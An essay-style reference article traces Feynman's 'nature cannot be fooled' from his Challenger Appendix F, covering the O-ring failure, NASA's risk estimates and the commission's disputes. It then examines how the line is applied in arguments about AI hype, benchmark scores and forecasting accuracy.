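# Feynman's "nature cannot be fooled" and its use in writing about AI safety

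## Where the sentence comes from

The physicist Richard Feynman (1918–1988) wrote "nature cannot be fooled" in 1986, after the loss of the American Space Shuttle Challenger. The phrase ends his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, printed as Appendix F of the official report on the accident. The full sentence is "For a successful technology, reality must take precedence over public relations ..." Writers on artificial intelligence now quote the line as a general rule, but Feynman was writing more narrowly about how NASA, the US space agency, had talked about the Shuttle's safety to Congress, to the public and to itself.

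### The accident and the commission

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986. All seven people aboard died, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. The main parts of a shuttle at launch were the winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large tank of liquid fuel, and two solid-fuel boosters, one on each side of the tank. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick and 37 feet around, had to keep the burning gas inside. On this flight, the seal in one joint of the right-hand booster failed. Smoke came out just after ignition, the leak plugged itself for a while, and about a minute into the flight a flame broke through and burned into the fuel tank.

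Feynman (1987), in a lecture printed in Caltech's magazine, explained why the rubber mattered so much. An O-ring in a car engine fills a gap of fixed width. In the booster, the joint was three times as thick as the wall, so when the rocket lit, the pressure bowed the wall outward and widened the gap at the joint. The rubber had to spring out and close that gap within a fraction of a second. Thiokol's engineers discovered the problem before any Shuttle flew and asked the manufacturer of the rings for advice. It replied that O-rings should not be used this way. On several later flights, hot gas burned away part of a ring (erosion) or leaked past it (blow-by), but NASA continued to fly the Shuttle.

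Cold made matters worse because it stiffens rubber. Challenger launched at 29°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. The night before, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, pressed the company to reconsider, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers.

President Reagan announced a commission of inquiry on 3 February and gave it 120 days, according to his remarks in the Reagan Library (1986). William Rogers, a former Attorney General and Secretary of State, chaired the commission, and Neil Armstrong was his deputy. The other members included the astronaut Sally Ride, the Air Force general Donald Kutyna and the test pilot Chuck Yeager. Four of the thirteen members were physicists.

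Feynman got his seat on the commission through William Graham, NASA's acting head and his former student. By his own account, he looked for an excuse to refuse because he avoided Washington on principle, but his wife Gweneth persuaded him to accept. He came to think his advantage was that he had no employer to protect, whereas Kutyna answered to the Air Force and Ride still worked for NASA. Before the first meeting, he spent a day with engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the second line of his notes mentions scorched O-rings.

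The famous demonstration began with a hint. Kutyna telephoned one Sunday, said he had been working on his carburettor, and asked what cold does to rubber. Feynman put the question to NASA and got back a stack of paper on how the material recovers over hours, which was no help with a gap that opens in a fraction of a second. So he took a piece of the real rubber out of a model of the joint. At the televised hearing of 11 February he squeezed it in a small clamp, held it in a glass of ice water and let it go. It stayed flat for several seconds. (He had tried this privately beforehand, he confessed, because a flop in public would have been awkward.)

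The test showed that at 32°F the rubber did not spring back quickly enough to seal the joint, but it did not show that cold alone destroyed Challenger. On the evening of the report's release, Feynman told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, a television news programme, that the commission had found too many other faults in the seal to blame temperature by itself. Irwin Goodwin's *Challenger calamity* (Physics Today, August 1986) notes that Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found in its own tests that the rings were less resilient at 75°F and almost without resilience at 50°F. Feynman demonstrated in about a minute, in front of television cameras, a fact that was already in company files.

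### How the appendix got into print

Later in the inquiry, Feynman looked into the main engines and the flight computers to find out whether the trouble was peculiar to the boosters. He wrote a paper on the results and sent it to Al Keel, the commission's executive officer, who promised to show it to everybody. Some time later Feynman noticed that Ride had not seen it, and neither had David Acheson, another member. Keel explained that he had meant the staff, but none of them had seen it either when Feynman asked.

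Feynman recalled that once the other members read his report, they all found a good deal in it that belonged somewhere in the commission's report. His style was too personal for the main text, so he agreed to make it an appendix. Keel then marked whole sections for deletion, saying they repeated the main report. Feynman answered that repetition does no harm in an appendix and that readers are better off with the argument in one place.

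At the same time, Feynman and Rogers were quarrelling over recommendations. The commission had agreed on nine when Rogers proposed a tenth, which strongly recommended that the government and the nation continue to support NASA. Feynman objected that the members had never discussed it and that the President had not asked about it. The recommendation reminded him of a briefing page he had seen in his first week, on which NASA called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" and, a few lines down, judged it safe to keep flying. Rogers told him that the members had voted by telephone and he had lost. Feynman rang three colleagues himself, and two had never heard of a tenth recommendation.

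Feynman then sent Rogers a telegram asking to have his signature taken off the report unless the tenth recommendation was removed and the appendix appeared without further changes to version 23, an agreed draft. Rogers and Keel asked Kutyna to change his mind. Kutyna opened the call by saying that he was on Feynman's side, then dutifully read out the arguments against him. Feynman eventually agreed to let the recommendation stay as a "concluding thought", with "strongly recommends" changed to "urges". Keel rang back to suggest "strongly urges", but Feynman refused.

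That is Feynman's own account, and it deserves some caution. Its several printed versions all come from him, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (Feynman, 1988) retells the 1987 lecture with slight changes. The memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988) covers the same ground. Feynman told the memoir to Ralph Leighton, as the Los Angeles Times' *Feynman's Farewell* (1988) notes, and Leighton had also edited the lecture.

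Feynman's earliest known account, given on the NewsHour on 9 June 1986, is also the mildest. He called the reported clash with Rogers "terribly exaggerated". He described the appendix as a note to colleagues that had grown into something more, and admitted to changing one sentence at the others' suggestion and correcting the grammar of another. He did not mention the telegram. He may have been protecting the report on the day it was released. The evidence for the threat still looks solid, because by August he had admitted to Physics Today that he at first refused to sign.

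The accounts differ more seriously on how the appendix was received. Feynman remembered general approval, but Physics Today reported that several members disliked its strong tone and that others had to persuade Rogers to publish it. If that report is right, repetition may not have been the only reason for Keel's deletions.

Later retellings make the story more dramatic. Motherboard (2016) says Feynman threatened to resign from the commission, but by his own account he threatened only to withdraw his name. It calls the appendix a minority report, though Feynman insisted to Physics Today that it was not a dissent. It also says he recommended that NASA suspend Shuttle flights, but in the appendix he asks only for realistic schedules. Physics Today connects Rogers's complaint that Feynman was becoming "a real pain" with the ice water and the impromptu press interviews, while Motherboard connects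 it with the fight over the appendix. Literary Hub's *How Legendary Physicist Richard Feynman Helped Crack the Case* says Rogers barred Feynman from NASA's headquarters. In the lecture, Rogers objects to a briefing there and then gives way. Late in the same lecture, Feynman praised Rogers and admitted having been a real problem for him.

The report that Reagan received almost certainly did not contain the sentence. The list of volumes in the Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986) puts Appendices A to D in the first volume, with the main report, and Appendix F in the second, which came later. Motherboard also reports that the President's copy lacked it. Feynman remembered the handover as taking place on a Thursday, with the text under embargo until Monday, but the transcript in the Reagan Library dates the Rose Garden ceremony to Monday 9 June. At the ceremony, Rogers said that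 all the members had agreed to the report. The next day Feynman held a news conference at Caltech and gave out the thirteen pages himself.

### The wording and how it spread

Feynman gave a rough version of the thought a day before the text appeared. Asked on the NewsHour what NASA most needed to do, he said it should be realistic and care much more about "the technical reality of the world" than about its public relations with the country and with Congress. He did not mention nature in that answer. Goodwin's August article ends with the finished sentence, worded exactly as in the official appendix. His quotation from the appendix's opening differs from the official text in a few small words, so either the Caltech handout differed slightly from the printed version or he copied loosely.

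NASA's text and Physics Today both print "nature" with a small n. Many people who quote the line write "Nature", which changes the tone but not the meaning. The short form "you can't fool nature" is not in Feynman's appendix. It leaves out the mention of public relations and the opening condition, "for a successful technology", so the reader can no longer tell who was trying to fool whom.

The appendix reached computer people early. On 16 March 1988, a month after Feynman's death, an engineer named Willie Smith circulated the full text of Feynman's *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* by e-mail. He apologised that it was too big for "a risks posting", presumably meaning the Risks Digest, an online forum about the dangers of computer systems. He recommended it partly for its lessons on how to do software and how not to. In his copy, the sentence appears only at the end,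 where Feynman put it.

At some point, somebody added the sentence to the top of the appendix. A University of Washington copy, which cites the website of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, has it in quotation marks above the introduction and again at the end. A Feynman text that a blogger posted for the accident's thirtieth anniversary, also credited to Kennedy, opens the same way. The Washington copy shares small departures from NASA's official text with Smith's e-mail (for example, a heading reads "Solid Rockets" instead of "Solid Fuel Rockets"), so the web version probably descends from the same typing as the e-mail. The motto must be a later addition, by someone other than Feynman as far as anyone can tell. In the original, the sentence is a verdict on the preceding pages about seals, turbine blades and software, but at the top it becomes a maxim that readers can repeat without reference to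 those pages.

### Two other remarks

People sometimes confuse the sentence with a better-known warning from "Cargo Cult Science", in which Feynman told Caltech's graduating class of 1974 that the first principle was not to fool themselves, and that they were the easiest people to fool. The two are related, and the appendix describes officials who "fooled themselves" about the O-rings. But the 1974 remark is advice about honesty in one's own research, while the closing line of 1986 is about the limits of persuasion for an agency with a product to sell.

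The other remark does concern thinking machines. In September 1985, four months before the accident, someone in a lecture audience asked Feynman whether a machine would ever think like a human being and be more intelligent than one. He doubted that machines would think the way people do, and compared them to aeroplanes, which fly but don't flap their wings like birds. He never connected this answer to "nature cannot be fooled", and the only computers he discusses in Appendix F are the ones that flew the Shuttle, so combining the two remarks does not give his view of AI.

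## What the appendix argues

Feynman begins Appendix F with a disagreement over the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Estimates ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one, so Feynman asked what caused management's "fantastic faith in the machinery."

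### The estimates

Past flights supported the high figures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. That rate includes the first few flights of new designs, when engineers are still finding the mistakes, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and perhaps a little better than 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. He doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the day. These figures are for a single rocket, and a Shuttle had two boosters, so its risk from them was twice as high.

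Ullian needed the number because he had to say whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges, which ground controllers could use to destroy it if it was falling towards a city. In his 1987 lecture, Feynman said that Ullian put the risk at about 1 in 100, which was high enough to justify the charges, but that senior NASA officials told him to leave them off because the Shuttle was so safe.

The officials' own figure had much weaker support. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, which Harry Jones wrote at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the safety studies that NASA needed because the Shuttle was going to launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The first study found that solid boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA then decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force, which put the rate near 1 in 100, complained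 that the study had gathered data and then disregarded it, apparently at the sponsor's direction. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

Feynman quotes what is presumably the same Johnson study. It argued that the old failures involved rockets without crews, whereas for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." He asked whether that meant the probability is close to 1 or ought to be. The study also said that crewed flight had historically been so successful that NASA had come to rely on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman thought this inconsistent, because officials were setting aside the record of uncrewed rockets while appealing to the record of crewed flights. He also asked why, if judgment was to replace statistics, the engineers' judgment was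 so far from management's.

Engineers disagreed with one another, as well as with managers, about how likely the main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, NASA management said 1 in 100,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers were therefore closer to NASA management than to the engineers at Marshall, so this wasn't simply a dispute between honest engineers and deluded managers. Rocketdyne had a product to defend, which may have influenced its engineers' estimate, though Feynman doesn't suggest this.

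The neat version comes largely from a scene in the 1987 lecture. At Marshall, Feynman asked three engineers and a manager, Mr Lovingood, to write down the probability that the engines would fail on a flight. The engineers all wrote something close to 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 percent confident, then "minus epsilon", and epsilon turned out to be 1 in 100,000. The scene involves only four people besides Feynman, none of them from Rocketdyne, and the engineers' figure differs a little from the one in the appendix.

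Feynman also made his own rough estimate of the chance of engine failure. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Engineers had since fixed many of the faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, equal to 500 missions for one engine, would bring at least one surprise, which gave a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This estimate excluded known but unsolved faults.

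### What 24 safe flights could show

The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch. A short calculation shows that this record was weak evidence for management's figure.

Suppose the risk was 1 in 100 on every flight, and each flight was independent of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99.98%. Because 24 successes are likely under both estimates, they should hardly change anybody's mind. Someone who began by giving the two estimates equal odds would end up at about 56 to 44 in favour of management's.

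After the loss on the 25th flight, the record favoured the engineers' higher estimate by nearly 800 to 1. The probability of 24 successes followed by a loss is about 0.79 × 0.01, or 0.0079, on the engineers' figure, and about 0.00001 on management's.

NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to confirm, with 95% confidence and from flights alone, that the risk was as low as 1 in 100,000. At its target of 24 flights a year, that would have taken more than 12,000 years.

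Feynman thought people could recognize the danger before an accident. If the real risk was nearer 1 in 100, the flights should produce near failures and other signs of trouble well before a disaster, and they did. The useful evidence was the condition of the returning boosters, which managers ignored when they counted only safe landings.

### Three ways of fooling oneself

The simplest mistake was to treat survival as proof of safety. At Flight Readiness Reviews, where NASA decided before each launch whether known risks were acceptable, people often argued that an earlier flight had taken the same risk and returned safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The designers had not expected any erosion or blow-by, so each case meant that the joint was behaving in a way nobody fully understood. The damage also varied between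 flights and between joints, and he saw no reason why it should not one day be enough to destroy the vehicle.

Officials also cited the damage as evidence of a margin of safety. On an earlier flight, 51-C, gas had eroded an O-ring to one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

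Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to bear three times its expected load, a safety factor of three, to allow for overloading or flawed material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Likewise, engineers did not design the O-rings to erode, so a ring that eroded by a third had no safety margin.

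Feynman also criticized the mathematical model behind the officials' confidence. It predicted erosion from the heat of the gas, using a formula fitted to data on a similar material. Some of those data points lay at twice the fitted curve and others at half of it, so a ring could easily erode twice as much as predicted even if the rest of the model was right. Nobody could predict the strength of the gas jet, because it depended on holes in the putty that protected the joint. Blow-by also showed that a seal could leak with little or no erosion, in which case the depth of the burn was the wrong thing to measure.

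The remaining mistake was to loosen the rules when the hardware could not meet them. Feynman's main example comes from the engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA started with a rule like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Under that rule, two sample engines must run for twice a given time without a failure before the engine is certified for that time. The FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. In the Shuttle's high-pressure fuel pumps, inspectors found cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. If anyone objected that this dropped the factor of two, NASA replied that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and that 1,375 was conservative because it was less than half of 3,800.

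Feynman rejected this reasoning. The uncracked turbine was a single sample, and two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The old rule would have set the limit at half the time blades had lasted, but NASA was now allowing the full time. Even 1,375 seconds was too high, because inspectors had last seen the blades uncracked at 1,100 seconds and the crack could have formed at any point in between. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Challenger was due to finish its flight with an engine very close to the limit, so a lower limit could have put that engine over it.

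Officials could also count only broken blades as failures, not cracked ones. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracking became a maintenance problem. Feynman admits that this "may in fact be true". Three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades without any breaking, and a new blade design seemed to have stopped the cracking. But nobody had shown that cracks always grow slowly enough for a blade to last through a mission.

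Feynman attributed the loosening of the criteria mainly to the launch schedule. Engineers could not meet the original criteria fast enough to keep the Shuttles flying, so people altered the criteria, usually with arguments that sounded logical. NASA's way of developing the engine made this worse. Builders of aircraft engines normally test materials first, then parts, then the whole engine. NASA had its engine designed and put together all at once, so finding out why a blade cracked could mean risking a complete engine.

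### The software

The flight software was Feynman's good example. It had more than 250,000 lines, and he thought the checking was of the highest quality. Programmers tested each new line, then each section, and then the complete system. A separate group then took what he calls an "adversary attitude" and tested the program as a customer would. If the group found an error, which had happened only about six times, people treated it as very serious and studied its cause.

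The programmers treated an error in a ground test almost as if it had happened in flight. Officials, by contrast, would count a flight as a success even when a booster seal had malfunctioned, because the Shuttle returned safely.

NASA management had recently suggested cutting back the software tests because the Shuttle had been flying for so long. Feynman objected that a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. He argued that NASA should save money by requesting fewer changes, while still testing each one just as thoroughly.

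His praise did not cover everything connected to the computers. Certain temperature sensors sometimes failed, and 18 months later NASA was still using them. It had to call off a launch when two failed at once, and then flew with the same kind of sensor again. (In the 1987 lecture he calls the avionics, meaning the Shuttle's electronics, "completely satisfactory". Either he had forgotten the sensors or he was thinking only of the software.)

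### What "public relations" meant

The closing sentence contrasts reality with public relations, by which Feynman meant something more specific than advertising. He offered two explanations for management's figure without choosing between them. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of "perfection and success" to keep its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the number, which would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers.

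Either way, he thought the worst consequence was that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. He wanted astronauts, like test pilots, to know their risks. He also wanted NASA to be frank with the public about costs, schedules and dangers, and if the government then refused to support the Shuttle, he wrote, "so be it". The sentence about nature follows directly.

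A year later Feynman had a theory that combined the two explanations. He told his Caltech audience that engineers and managers had all wanted the same thing during the Moon programme. Afterwards NASA had a large organisation to keep busy and had to persuade Congress to pay for it, so it exaggerated how cheap the Shuttle would be and how often it would fly. Engineers knew that the promises were impossible, but the people at the top preferred not to hear this, so that they could be more "honest" with Congress. Feynman warned that this was only a theory and that many people had told him it was wrong.

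Jones gives some support for it, citing a 1989 magazine article. During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's head feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. But the same episode helps explain how managers could have been sincere. Apollo went on to land crews on the Moon without losing anyone in space, so people who remembered the episode had some reason to think that risk calculations were far too pessimistic.

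### How the argument has held up

The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about 1 loss in 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. Feynman had concluded that the risk was "of the order of a percent", which fits the whole record well.

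For the early flights, even 1 in 100 now looks optimistic. In 2011 NASA's safety office at Johnson used three decades of experience to estimate what the risk had been at each stage. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), which relays a report in Florida Today, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight, so the exact numbers depend on the version. If the risk was around 1 in 10, the engineers who said 1 in 100 were too optimistic by a factor of ten, and management by a factor of ten thousand.

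These figures come from a model, and the flights can't confirm them. If the risk per flight was 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights was only 8%. But the chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about 0.8% whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The flight record after the accident therefore all but ruled out management's number, but it didn't show whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 was closer to the truth.

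John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, told Florida Today that there was no way to know the real risk at the time. Benjamin and colleagues partly support him. They estimate that the risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found, mainly because people had underrated the dangers that later destroyed two Shuttles. But they also list an outside estimate from 1983 of about 1 in 35. It relied more on data than a 1982 estimate, which was based on engineering judgment and put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A reader of the 1983 study would not have believed a figure of 1 in 100,000, even though nobody could have known the exact risk.

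Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, reports a result that bears on the habit of trusting past success. The Shuttle's risk barely fell over its first 25 flights, despite its operators' growing experience, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger. It fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents made those sources obvious.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agrees with Feynman about the schedule and the cracked turbine blades. It attributes unsafe launches to the push for 24 flights a year, and acknowledges that Congress and the White House helped create that pressure. The committee also admits that it took successful flights as a sign that all was well. Congress therefore seems less like an innocent victim of NASA's salesmanship, since it had wanted to hear about frequent, cheap flights.

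The committee disagreed with the Rogers Commission about communication, and its objection also applies to Feynman's picture of managers cut off from their engineers. Information about the joints had reached every level of Shuttle management, but nobody had proposed grounding the fleet. The committee blamed several years of poor technical decisions by people who had the facts but did not grasp how serious they were.

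The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote the 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, had expected to find that managers deliberately broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. But when she read the original records, she found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and had followed it consistently, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She concluded that the commission had misunderstood NASA's language. For example, it took a "waiver" to mean that somebody had ignored a requirement, but at NASA a waiver was a formal decision that followed a risk assessment.

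Vaughan found a process that she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers saw damage to a seal, analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable and flew again. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted, so the standard slipped without anybody deciding to lower it. "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster," she later wrote, in a line Jones quotes.

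This is close to what Feynman said about past flights, but Vaughan rejected his comparison to Russian roulette. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she insisted that people were relying on engineering analysis. She is probably right about their state of mind, and that supports Feynman's suggestion that managers believed what they said, but it doesn't make the analysis sound. People can follow every rule and still be wrong to find a burnt seal reassuring, and as Jones remarks, the rules themselves may have been bad. Vaughan also criticised NASA's leaders, arguing in later work that blaming middle managers suited the agency because the programme could not have survived if the public had understood how risky the Shuttle was.

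The loss of Columbia gave Vaughan's account some support. Foam had struck Shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had kept flying. In 2003 a piece of foam broke Columbia's wing, and another crew of seven died. The accident board, which drew on Vaughan's work, found that schedule pressure and "inadequate concern over deviations from expected performance" had returned, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *NASA's failure to ensure safety in human space flight*.

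Jones thinks people who focus on culture miss the more basic fault, the Shuttle's design. The crew sat beside the rockets instead of above them, behind fragile heat tiles, with no means of escape during launch. In Jones's view, better habits might have prevented either accident, but a vehicle like that would eventually have failed in some other way. Feynman did not go that far, but he did ask NASA to compare the Shuttle realistically with other ways of getting into space.

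## The sentence in arguments about AI hype

Few writers seem to have applied Feynman's sentence to claims about what AI can do. One reader posted it in full under *How long does AI hype take to die?* (2023), a photo essay by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of the AI industry. The reader added the words "Channeling Richard Feynman" and a smiley. Marcus didn't use the sentence in the essay.

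The fullest use of the sentence is in *Nature Cannot Be Fooled*, an entry in the online encyclopedia You On AI Field Guide. The entry has no date or named author, so it carries little authority. It argues that people should judge an AI system by how it behaves when somebody tries hard to break it, and that its makers should publish anything that might count against their claims. It also contrasts Challenger, where the Shuttle failed in full view, with language models, whose mistakes are small and scattered, such as an invented citation in a fluent paragraph. A model's false statements sound as confident as its true ones, so the user gets no signal that one is wrong.

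The entry then claims that the gap between promise and performance will eventually show itself. That doesn't follow. A burnt-through joint destroys the vehicle whether or not anybody inspects it, but an invented citation can do its harm without anybody ever tracing it. If the errors are that quiet, somebody has to go and count them. The entry's history is also too neat, because it sets management against the engineers and leaves out Rocketdyne's engineers, who were closer to management. (A second entry, the Field Guide's *Richard Feynman*, quotes the sentence only as part of his biography.)

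It is also unclear what "nature" would mean for AI. Tufte (2007), in *Richard Feynman's "Nature cannot be fooled"*, goes through the sentence clause by clause and takes "nature" to mean physical laws, which hold regardless of what anyone wishes. He shortens this to "You can't pitch Nature." This reading fits rubber and hot gas better than a chatbot, whose output is mostly for human readers, who can be fooled. For AI, "reality" has to mean something looser, such as whether the work holds up when somebody relies on it.

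Other writers who cite Feynman in arguments about AI mostly prefer his 1974 speech. Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?* (2026) doesn't quote the 1986 sentence. It opens with the warning against fooling oneself, retells the ice-water demonstration, and imagines Feynman in the back row at an AI product launch, where the demo works once and nobody asks what happens when the input is strange or incomplete. An article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, mentions "cargo cult science", his term for research that copies the outward forms of science, when it discusses the idea that GPT-4 was an early general intelligence. deskennedy, in *Why the Planes Will Not Come*, applies the same phrase to companies that announce AI pilots and roadmaps but can't name anything new they can do. That piece is an invented interview with Feynman that deskennedy made with the AI model Claude, so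 it isn't evidence of what Feynman would have thought.

### Scores as publicity

Feynman's sentence would support the argument that demonstrations and benchmark scores are like NASA's public relations, and that only performance in use counts as reality. A company chooses what to show in a demonstration, so the audience sees the inputs that work. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, is harder to stage, but a company can still train its model on similar tasks and announce only the flattering scores. Customers then use the model on work that nobody picked in advance.

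Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the strongest current version of the argument against AI hype in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, though they don't use Feynman's sentence. They wrote it in 2026 to answer an essay in Nature by Chen and colleagues, who held that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant a system that copes flexibly with a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accuse others of quietly redefining it as high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

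This complaint is the closest to Appendix F, which describes how NASA loosened its rule on turbine blades once the blades could no longer meet it. But critics can also cheat, by tightening the standard each time a machine meets it, so the comparison with NASA only helps if both sides set the standard beforehand.

Their evidence against benchmarks is more concrete. They cite the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which reportedly relied on conversational tricks and gullible judges to pass the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They also cite a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues, in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes in the data. A model that can answer without the key information is presumably relying on some pattern in the test, so its score is poor evidence of how well it would do with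 a patient.

They also argue that even good behaviour doesn't establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same output. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. In a recent study, people and language models often agreed on how reliable news sources were, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to answer confidently.

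Feynman would have recognised part of this. He objected to flying on a seal that worked for reasons nobody understood, because nobody could say when it would stop working. An unfamiliar mechanism is therefore a good reason to run more tests under unfamiliar conditions, but it isn't evidence that the system will fail them. The pigeons, for example, sorted photographs they had never seen before. If a critic rules out behaviour as evidence altogether, no experiment could change his mind. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they ask for reliability and for success on new kinds of task, and people can test for both.

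### Results since 2025

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures real-world performance more closely than most benchmarks do. It tests AI agents on paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

Anyone who concluded at the time that agents couldn't yet replace freelancers was right. But a score like that applies only to the agents tested, so it didn't show what later agents could do.

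Human judges can be fooled, unlike an O-ring, but a client who pays for a logo has little to judge it by except whether people think it is good.

A model whose high score on single questions looks excellent in an announcement can also fail often enough at longer work for an employer to notice. Suppose the model has a 97% chance of being right at each step, and its errors are independent. It would get five steps in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97 to the fifth power), and all the steps of a twenty-step job right only about 54% of the time.

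The sceptics' case is weaker in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed AI's solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems to fast search and recombination of known techniques, and added that some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity can't explain two later results. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem from 1946. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in analysis, and the company published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check is about as close as AI gets to Tufte's sense of "nature", because publicity can't make a false proof pass it. These results don't show that the same models are dependable at ordinary office work.

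Forecasts also show who was fooled. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

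Todd includes himself among those who were too slow. In March 2025 he argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for the hype of AI company bosses. He had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

"Almost everyone" is a little strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey about 2025 alone, in which the median forecast was mostly close. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. They were far off only on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. By Epoch AI's figures, models passed the FrontierMath score Todd predicted a year earlier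 than he expected, so the respondents, forecasting one year ahead, did much better than he did forecasting nearly two years ahead.

Some people also expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own group's scenario, which describes AI reaching superintelligence over the course of 2027. On the measures they could quantify, they found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026. Promoters and sceptics have both been wrong, but over this period the sceptics were more wrong.

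Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. High benchmark scores don't refute this sceptical forecast, and it remains open because most of the ten years have yet to pass.

### Warnings as publicity

Critics of the industry also make the opposite charge, that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made an earlier version of this charge in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and merely turns them into threats. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and other outside critics, while the newer charge is that AI companies write the criti-hype themselves.

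Critics argue that warnings of catastrophe can attract investors, because a machine that might end civilisation must be very powerful. They add that such warnings may distract people from present harms, or encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They can point to 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

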